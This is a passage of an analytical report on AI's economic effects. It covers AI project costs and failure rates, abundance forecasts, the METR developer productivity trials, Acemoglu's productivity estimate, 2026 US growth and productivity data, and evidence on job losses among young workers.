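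| AI, with the riskiest fifth reviewed | $2,100 | 65% |
| AI, with everything reviewed | $3,500 | 42% |
| AI, unreviewed, with 5% wrong | $5,500 | 8% |

The example is unfair to AI in one way, because it assumes that people make no mistakes. If staff get 2% of cases wrong and each error costs the same $100, their true cost is $8 a case, and even unreviewed AI saves 31%. A company that counts the cost of AI errors should also count the cost of staff errors, which many companies have never measured.

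It is also unfair to people because it leaves out the cost of setting the system up. Express Computer reports that Gartner tells buyers to expect ten ancillary costs for every AI tool, plus training and change management. Suppose these costs total $50,000 and the company saves $2.50 a case while reviewing everything. It would need 20,000 cases to recover the money, which would take 20 months at 1,000 cases a month. Measuring the return after six months would show a $35,000 loss on a project that would eventually make money.

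### Do ordinary IT projects do better?

Technology projects were failing long before companies tried AI. RAND cited an estimate that 80% of AI projects fail, which it said was twice the rate for corporate IT projects without AI. That would put the rate for those projects at about 40%. Gartner's surveys suggest a smaller gap. In its 2024 survey of 3,186 technology executives in 88 countries, 48% of digital initiatives met or exceeded their targets for business results and 52% missed them, according to APMdigest's *Only 48% of Digital Initiatives Meet or Exceed Their Business Outcome Targets*. The comparable failure rate for AI in 2026 would be about 80%, if success meant the same thing in both surveys.

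AI projects probably fail more often than ordinary ones, but the claim that they fail "twice as often" depends on an estimate that nobody has traced to a count of projects. AI use cases also include many early experiments, while a digital initiative with a target has usually already been approved by someone who could have rejected it.

Many practitioners would reply that a high failure rate is normal when people try something new. In UQ Business School's *Question the hype*, Evan Shellshear argues that an AI project is "highly likely" to fail and that this is "not always a bad thing". His co-author, Doug Gray, says most of his projects failed more than once before they worked. A drug company would not close its laboratory because most of its compounds failed, and a business whose pilots never fail is probably trying only things it already knows will work.

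This is a good defence of cheap, quick failures. Ten pilots at $20,000 each cost $200,000, and one that earns $300,000 a year pays for all of them. The defence is much weaker for a $5 million system that nobody uses and nobody will cancel, and most companies have no rule for cancelling one. More than a third of AI projects ran over budget, according to ITPro. Gartner's Daryl Plummer told executives in October that the one project in five that succeeds now costs them 18 times as much as it did two years earlier. If he is even roughly right, it has become much harder for companies to write off failed experiments as the cost of learning.

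## Radical abundance: from faster tasks to a richer economy

A company or country can gain overall from AI even if most of its AI projects fail. The leaders of the AI industry promise far more, predicting an economy so productive that scarcity mostly disappears.

### Three promises

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what powerful AI could do if all goes well. He predicted that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration, but only in that area of science. The 5 to 10 years would begin once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He called 20% annual economic growth in developing countries a "dream scenario", so that figure is an ambition rather than a forecast. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in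 under four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He gave no growth rate, but he wrote that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. He put the electricity for an average ChatGPT question at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent would buy enough electricity for about 200 questions.

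Elon Musk makes the boldest claim. In May 2024 he said that in a benign future probably nobody would need a job, and everyone would have a "universal high income" with no shortage of goods or services. In November 2025 he said work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He didn't define a high income, but if it means twice today's average for everybody, output per person would have to grow 3.5% a year for 20 years, or 7.2% a year for 10, and the income would have to be shared equally. Nothing in the economic data of 2024 or 2025 supported this forecast, so it was hype.

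All three promises depend on the same chain:

1. AI makes individual tasks faster.
2. Workers get more done in a day, instead of losing the time elsewhere.
3. Firms produce more with the same staff and equipment.
4. Productivity rises across the whole country.
5. Goods get cheaper, or incomes rise, for people in general.

### Does AI make tasks faster?

Many experiments have found that AI speeds up programmers, but a lot of them used artificial tasks or measures that AI can inflate, such as lines of code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that avoided both problems.

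They recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source programs that the developers had known for an average of five years. The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing reported bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each job. Because the jobs were listed before the coin flip, nobody could improve the result by splitting one job into three. The developers earned $150 an hour and did 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

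The jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had saved 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

This result shows a striking degree of self-deception, but it covers only a narrow use of AI. A developer who knows a million lines of code well has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer does, and these projects had very high standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the finding might not hold for other settings or later models.

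METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The design was the same except that the pay fell to $50 an hour. This time many developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another never completed any of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

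METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks developers had probably become faster than in early 2025, and that the true gain was probably larger than these estimates because the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the gain.

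In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing jobs could matter. TFD found a 6% time saving overall, and 12% on jobs where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the jobs and developers were missing and that they resembled the best cases in the data. TFD chose assumptions that favour large savings, so 20% is closer to a generous guess than a central one. However, nobody in the data had listed many jobs like the one that takes 2 hours instead of 20, so the analysis can't rule out a larger saving.

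The estimate for the original developers moved from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster in the second. The first trial is still more famous, and people sometimes cite it as if nothing had changed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the later estimate for these developers as essentially unchanged.

### Faster tasks inside slower jobs

Suppose AI does make coding much faster. How much faster does the whole project get? Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computers inspired in the 1960s:

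*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the faster part used to take, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and becomes twice as fast, the whole project becomes 1.18 times as fast. If coding takes no time, *p*/*s* falls to zero and the project becomes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast, which is the most any coding tool can achieve while the other 70% stays the same.

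The other 70% can also get slower. If reviewing the extra code adds work equal to 20% of the original project, then even instantaneous coding gives a speed-up of only 1.11. Something like this seems to be happening. *Vibe Coding* reports on data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had all risen several times faster than output. This shows why speeding up individual workers doesn't automatically speed up the firm. It doesn't show that the teams lost overall, because these are percentage rises, and doubling a small number of bugs may do less harm than the benefit from a 10% gain in output.

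The economist Luis Garicano applies the same reasoning to science. He expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but he doubts the growth rates people in Silicon Valley predict. In an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed out that inventing any number of compounds to treat cancer doesn't help much if each one still needs years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

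If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. To reach Amodei's tenfold acceleration, AI would have to cut the total time by 90%, which would require shortening the trials too.

Amodei anticipated this objection. He argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. AI could also choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail. A laboratory could then get far more successful drugs a year even if each one still took eight years to test, because Amdahl's law limits how soon the first drug arrives but not how many arrive together. Still, a treatment that is supposed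 to add ten years to people's lives would take a long time to test.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For modest changes the formula is simple:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

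He got the share of tasks by multiplying two estimates. A 2023 study of what language models could speed up implied that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value in the economy. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years. The product is 4.6%.

He estimated the saving at 27% of labour costs by averaging two experiments with early AI assistants, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%). Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total saving on an affected task is about 14.4%. The result is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years.

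Because of progress since 2024, both parts of the task share are very probably too low. The 20% came from judgements about GPT-4, and METR's time horizon has since risen from about four minutes to at least 16 hours. The 23% reflects the high cost of building a separate vision system for each job, whereas a firm can now apply one general model to thousands of jobs. The 27% saving is also out of date, but it is less clear what should replace it. Agents can now finish some freelance projects on their own, which saves much more than 27%, but METR's first trial found a loss. Labour's share of costs has hardly changed.

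Here is what the formula gives with bigger numbers:

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

The third row assumes that firms automate every task GPT-4 could have affected, and that the saving is twice Acemoglu's figure. That would be a very good decade for productivity, but not radical abundance. In the last row, American productivity would grow at roughly twice its normal rate, which is still far from 20% a year. So even if Acemoglu's estimate is several times too low, the abundance forecasts could still be wrong.

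In October 2026, Acemoglu wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities" but that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

### The case for explosive growth

The strongest reply to Acemoglu is that his formula counts cost savings on existing tasks but omits the most important effect, that AI might also do the research that produces new technology. Economists who study this possibility use "explosive growth" to mean about 30% a year, the threshold in a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy.

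The argument is that economic growth sped up for thousands of years because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop broke in the last two centuries because richer families began having fewer children, so extra wealth stopped producing extra inventors. If AI can do research, the loop can restart. A richer economy builds more computers, which run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make the economy richer still.

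Physical work matters just as much. In an ordinary economy, extra machines run out of people to operate them, so doubling the machines might raise output by only a third. If machines can replace the workers too, doubling them doubles output. The growth rate of such an economy is then

*g* = *i* × *a* − *d*

where *i* is the share of output that people invest, *a* is the yearly output per dollar of machines and *d* is the share of the machines that wears out each year. Suppose people invest 30% of output and 5% of the machines wear out. If a dollar of machines, including the ones that replace workers, produces 33 cents a year, the economy grows about 5% a year. If it produces a dollar a year, the economy grows 25%.

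Replacing all human labour is therefore not enough for explosive growth. The machines also have to be very productive for their cost, and they might not be, at least at first. Better technology would raise *a*, which is why the forecast depends on AI doing both research and physical work. Ideas also get harder to find, so explosive growth requires the number of AI systems doing research to grow faster than the problems get harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

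Supporters and sceptics can both appeal to Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work in negligible time, the speed-up is at most tenfold. At 99% the limit is a hundredfold, and at 100% there is no limit. The two sides disagree mostly about the last few per cent. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that if AI can do everything people do, and do it better, the rest follows almost by definition. He has heard no good reason to think any human task is permanently out of reach, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing the task and train a model on the recordings.

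This argument fairly shifts the burden of proof, given how badly predictions of permanent limits have done. But it is about what AI can eventually do, with no date given, and it leaves out tasks that people or governments reserve for humans, such as approving a drug. Mainstream forecasters don't expect explosive growth soon. Large Wall Street firms predict that the American economy will grow 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, down from about 2.6% in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

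### What the American economy did in 2026

US output, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast, but growth was 2.2% in the second quarter, and the faster rate would have to continue for years to look like a break with the past. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. New data on software prices accounted for much of the increase in measured investment, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). When statisticians find that software was cheaper than they thought, they count the same spending as more software.

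Productivity is closer to what the promises are about. Output per hour worked rose at a 3.6% annual rate in the quarter, according to a preliminary estimate published before the revision to output. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the change over a full year is a better guide. It was 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

A rise of 2.1% is close to the recent average. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain most of that improvement, because the period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. But if AI accounted for even a third of the 0.7-point difference, it would add as much to productivity in less than three years as Acemoglu expects in ten, though his measure of productivity isn't quite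 the same.

**How much growth comes from building data centres?** Estimates differ more than tenfold:

| Who | Period | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Torsten Slok, Apollo | Recent growth | About 1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | AI spending so far | About 0.1 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Forecast for 2027 | 0.6 points, or 0.2 without semiconductors |
| Menzie Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | Near zero, after subtracting AI-related imports |

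Slok's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), and Goldman's lower figure comes from 方's *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (2026).

Imports probably explain much of the difference. If an American company spends $100 million on servers and buys $90 million of them from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million. But gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the imports, and the purchase adds $10 million to GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn finds that spending on computers and software and imports of computers and chips made about equal and opposite contributions in the third quarter. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly American work, so the true total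 is somewhat above zero.

Goldman's forecast has two versions because official figures undercount investment in semiconductors, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Goldman expects AI spending to pass $900 billion a year by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027. This spending adds to growth only when it increases, so if companies spent $900 billion in each of two years, they would add nothing to growth in the second year.

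None of these estimates measures abundance. Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody ever uses the centre. A large contribution to GDP from construction shows how much companies are investing in AI, but the benefit has to come later from what people do with it.

*Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, looked for that benefit directly by surveying almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Both the reported effects and the forecast are executives' guesses, much like their estimates of AI's effect on profit. Still, the forecast gain is twice what Acemoglu predicted over ten years, and a tiny fraction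 of what Musk's universal high income would need.

### Cheaper goods for everyone

The last link in the chain is the weakest so far. American consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026, according to The Rio Times. AI is probably not the main cause, but it has made some things more expensive. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter because AI companies were buying so many chips. Construction other than data centres has been shrinking since the start of 2025, and Baker blames AI for drawing away workers and materials. The rise in computer prices could be temporary, since high prices encourage manufacturers to build more chip factories.

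Higher productivity doesn't guarantee that everybody gains from it. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1% while hourly pay, after inflation, rose 1.0%, according to The Tribune. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share had been falling long before language models existed, so the figure isn't evidence that AI caused the drop. But it does show that "high income" need not be "universal". Even if AI companies delivered the machines, most people would still depend on wages, taxes or ownership of shares to benefit from them.

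### Fast machines, slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, offer an influential explanation of why the economy has changed so much less than AI models have. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates improvement in AI methods from the building of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products into regular use. Diffusion is slow because people have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and sometimes change the law. As a review in the online law journal Jotwell notes, buying more chips from Nvidia doesn't speed up this work.

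Their favourite precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

Better models don't refute this argument, because it never depended on AI progress stalling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says in a section heading that readers won over by GPT-5's disappointing launch may not have understood the thesis. It also stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

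By November 2026 the contrast had become much sharper. Hanania finds the missing effects more puzzling because the capability forecasts succeeded. He asks about growth and disruption, "How much longer do we have to wait for these things?" That is a fair question for anyone who expected transformation as soon as models got good, but it is less troubling for people who always expected a delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor support their slow-diffusion argument by comparing AI's adoption with that of the personal computer. *ai is not normal technology* objects that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, since they took off in years rather than decades. It also argues that surveys of adults miss companies' use of AI through their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users. Programming supports the case for faster adoption. In about three years, AI went from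 a curiosity to writing nearly half of the average developer's code. But programming also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because firms' output rose much less than their use of the tools.

AI revenue also grew faster than almost anyone forecast, which would be unlikely if firms were barely using the technology. But it is still small relative to the economy. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 would be about 0.3% of the American economy even if every customer were American. If customers got three dollars of value for each dollar they spent, the benefit would be about 1% of the economy.

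Other economists expect productivity to dip or stall before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm where 100 people make 100 units a day might assign ten of them to reorganise the work around AI. For two years it would make 90 units a day with the same staff, so its measured productivity would fall by 10%. Once the new system started, it would make 120. Statisticians looking only at the first two years would conclude that AI had failed.

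Productivity gains have lagged behind new technology before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth rose sharply from about 1995. But people can use a lag to explain away any disappointing figure unless they say how long it should last. The productivity boom of the 1920s came about forty years after the first power stations, and the computer boom came about fourteen years after IBM's first personal computer. Counting from ChatGPT's release, a delay like electricity's would put AI's boom in the early 2060s, and one like the computer's would put it around 2036. The abundance Altman predicts for the 2030s would require AI to spread at least as fast as the computer did and to raise productivity much more.

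## Job loss: the predictions and the employment data

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Any prediction that AI would cause mass unemployment by now was wrong. But AI can take work away from people without changing the unemployment rate, and the most alarming prediction isn't due until 2030.

### Five ways to describe lost work

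Suppose a translation agency with ten translators starts using AI. People might describe the results in any of these terms:

- *Exposure* is the share of the translators' tasks that AI could do or speed up. It might be 80% on the first day, when nobody has lost anything.
- *Displacement* happens when AI does work that a person used to do, or would have done, and the job or the opening disappears.
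- A *layoff* happens when the agency dismisses somebody to cut staff. If it dismisses two translators because AI does their work, that is displacement. If it dismisses them because its biggest client left, it isn't.
- *Reduced hiring* happens when two translators retire and the agency doesn't replace them. Nobody gets dismissed, but two beginners miss out on a first job.
- *Unemployment* covers only people who have no job, are available for work and are looking for it, as IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) explains. A dismissed translator who becomes a teaching assistant isn't unemployed. Officially, neither is one who gives up looking.

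### The predictions and their deadlines

The most quoted number in this debate, 47%, is the share of American workers in occupations that a 2013 study rated as highly exposed to automation. Two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, worked with a group of machine-learning specialists to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a program on those labels and on nine measures of what each occupation demands, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then used the program to estimate the probability that each of 702 American occupations could be automated, and counted those above 70% as highly exposed.

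Frey and Osborne thought computers might become able to do these jobs within a decade or two, but they said plainly that they were not estimating how many jobs would be lost. Many people have quoted the 47% as a forecast of job losses. Researchers working with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later put the share at 9%. They looked at the tasks that individual workers reported, because two people with the same job title often do different tasks.

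In May 2025 Dario Amodei said AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). He also said it could "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* quotes this prediction to argue that no such losses have come. The first year ended in May 2026 without a spike, and the fifth ends in May 2030. With the present labour force of 170.5 million, 10% unemployment would mean 17 million people out of work, about ten million more than in November.

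Because Amodei said "could", almost no result would prove his forecast wrong. As a statement of risk it was defensible in 2025, but no employment data at the time supported the figure of one half. Sam Altman has since said he expected AI to have displaced more people by now than it has, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026).

They also quote Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock and worried that when the 2026 graduates entered the workforce, "we could see the highest unemployment rate among them in years". His forecast is more useful than most because researchers could check it within months.

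The investment bank Goldman Sachs predicts much slower job loss. It expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers, or some 15 million people, over a decade. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), which reports the forecast, gives the bank's earlier estimate as 6–7%. Goldman is counting everyone who will leave their present job because of AI, including those who later find other work.

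### From tasks to jobs: the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the most famous prediction about a single occupation. He told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, though he allowed that it might take ten.

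Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 essay for the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only about reading images. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His prediction overlooked the other tasks that make up a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients, supervising scans and teaching.

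If AI took over five-sixths of the reading, radiologists would need about 30% less time per scan. Hospitals would then need about 30% fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but cheaper scans might lead doctors to order more. Hinton himself has said that if doctors became five times as efficient, people would get five times as much health care.

What happens to employment depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. The sum goes like this:

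1. The labour needed per scan falls to 0.7 of what it was.
2. Suppose the price falls by the same proportion, also to 0.7.
3. With an elasticity of *ε*, the number of scans is multiplied by 0.7^(−*ε*).
4. Employment is labour per scan times the number of scans, so it is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7^(−*ε*), which equals 0.7^(1 − *ε*).

| Elasticity of demand | Change in scans | Change in radiologists' jobs |
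|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | None |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |
| 2 | +104% | +43% |

The same AI system could therefore destroy a sixth of the jobs in one occupation and add a fifth in another.

The second step is the most likely to fail. If hospitals keep half of the saving, the price drops by only 15%, and even an elasticity of 1.5 leads to 11% fewer jobs. Keeping employment level would take an elasticity of about 2.2. Elasticity also tends to fall as people get enough of something, and people need only so many scans. Rising demand can preserve jobs only while people still do part of the work, because extra scans would employ nobody if AI did all of it.

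An ageing population also needs more scans, so the radiologists' success doesn't prove that AI created work for them. But occupations exposed to AI often grow. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy, found that occupations with higher AI exposure grew faster between 2005 and 2023. Most of those years came before language models, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of agents. More recently, the number of paralegals rose by about 11% between 2023 and 2025, while total American employment rose by about 2%. The comparison comes from The Economist and is repeated in The Western Journal's *It's Not All Doom and Gloom* (2026).

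### Young workers and the 19% gap

The strongest evidence that AI may already be reducing employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do.

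They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

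The 19% is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed occupations and in other occupations, though people often misread it as the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Part of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations, and some of that growth may be people the exposed occupations didn't hire. Suppose each group of occupations starts with 100 young workers, and ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The totals are then 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, but total employment is unchanged. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, which is still poor because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

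The fall came almost entirely from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs.

One result from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors points to AI in particular. Using data on what people ask Claude to do, they separated occupations where AI mostly does a task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10% lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. The effect shrank steadily with age and almost vanished for the oldest workers. Occupations where AI mostly helps did not show this pattern.

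Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call these findings descriptive rather than proof of cause, and they report a serious discrepancy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, an estimate compatible with no gap. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also admit that after they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices. The 19% figure describes a set of mostly large firms well, but the gap for the country as a whole could be much smaller.

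### Studies that find little, and others that find harm

Fairlie and Wu examined how the 2026 graduates fared, using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were not studying, and compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. Graduates' unemployment runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so a comparison with spring would show a rise every June even if the job market had not worsened.

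Fairlie and Wu did not find the spike in unemployment among young graduates that Fink feared. Unemployment in this group also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. When they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, the rate was nearly two points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The Budget Lab at Yale University reached a similar conclusion for the wider workforce. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment either.

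The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

Goldman Sachs analysed more than 15,000 people who had lost their jobs and were out of work at some point between 2016 and 2025, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. The survey data it used don't record whether AI was to blame, so the bank scored each person on their occupation's exposure to AI, their industry's use of AI and whether their employer had abolished the position. It classed the top 30% as likely displaced by AI. From 2025, these people took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless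 a year later.

Calling a fixed 30% "displaced by AI" is a guess, and it would produce a displaced group even in a year without any AI. But Goldman can fairly reply that the same scoring found no significant difference for layoffs before 2023. Something has changed since then for people who lose this kind of job, though weak demand for office workers could also explain it. Workers classed as likely displaced needed about five extra weeks to return to full employment if they were 35 or older, and about three if they were younger. AI exposure seems to go with fewer openings for beginners and slower recoveries for older people who are laid off.

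In a survey by Dixon, about 3% of people reported losing a job to AI. If that held for the whole American labour force, it would be about five million people, roughly 25 times as many as companies have announced. Some of the difference may be real, since companies' layoff counts leave out people like freelance illustrators who lose their clients. But laid-off workers rarely know why their employer chose them, and in any survey a few people tick the wrong box, which can greatly distort a figure as low as 3%.

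If AI makes some workers less valuable, their pay might fall before they lose their jobs, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that AI is lowering wages. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report slower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) puts the difference at 6.7 percentage points and notes that only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so one or two unusual occupations could produce the result. By contrast, the job site Indeed found that advertisements for exposed jobs offered 5.7% higher pay, or 2.4% after adjusting for job title and seniority, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). The ADP data show little difference in base pay either way.

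### How these results fit together

Most of the disagreement disappears once each study is matched to what it measures.

The first reason is that the affected group is too small to change the total much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those young, exposed workers lowers total employment by at most 0.6%, which is easy to miss in a workforce that grew by 6%. A study of the whole labour market, like Yale's, could therefore find no effect even if AI had caused all of those losses.

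Hiring can also fall without any layoffs. An employer that stops replacing people who leave will shrink every year. This affects people who would otherwise have been offered jobs, but they don't know it, and no company announces the jobs it leaves unfilled.

They may not become unemployed, either. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data. But she would not be counted among employed young programmers in the ADP data, and her low pay would pull down earnings in the Census data.

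Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise rules out a large rise in unemployment among graduates in general, but unemployment could still have risen for some of them. Suppose a fifth of graduates have highly exposed degrees, and only their unemployment rate goes up, by 3 points. The average for all graduates then goes up by 0.6 points, which a household survey can hardly distinguish from chance.

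### What else could have stopped the hiring?

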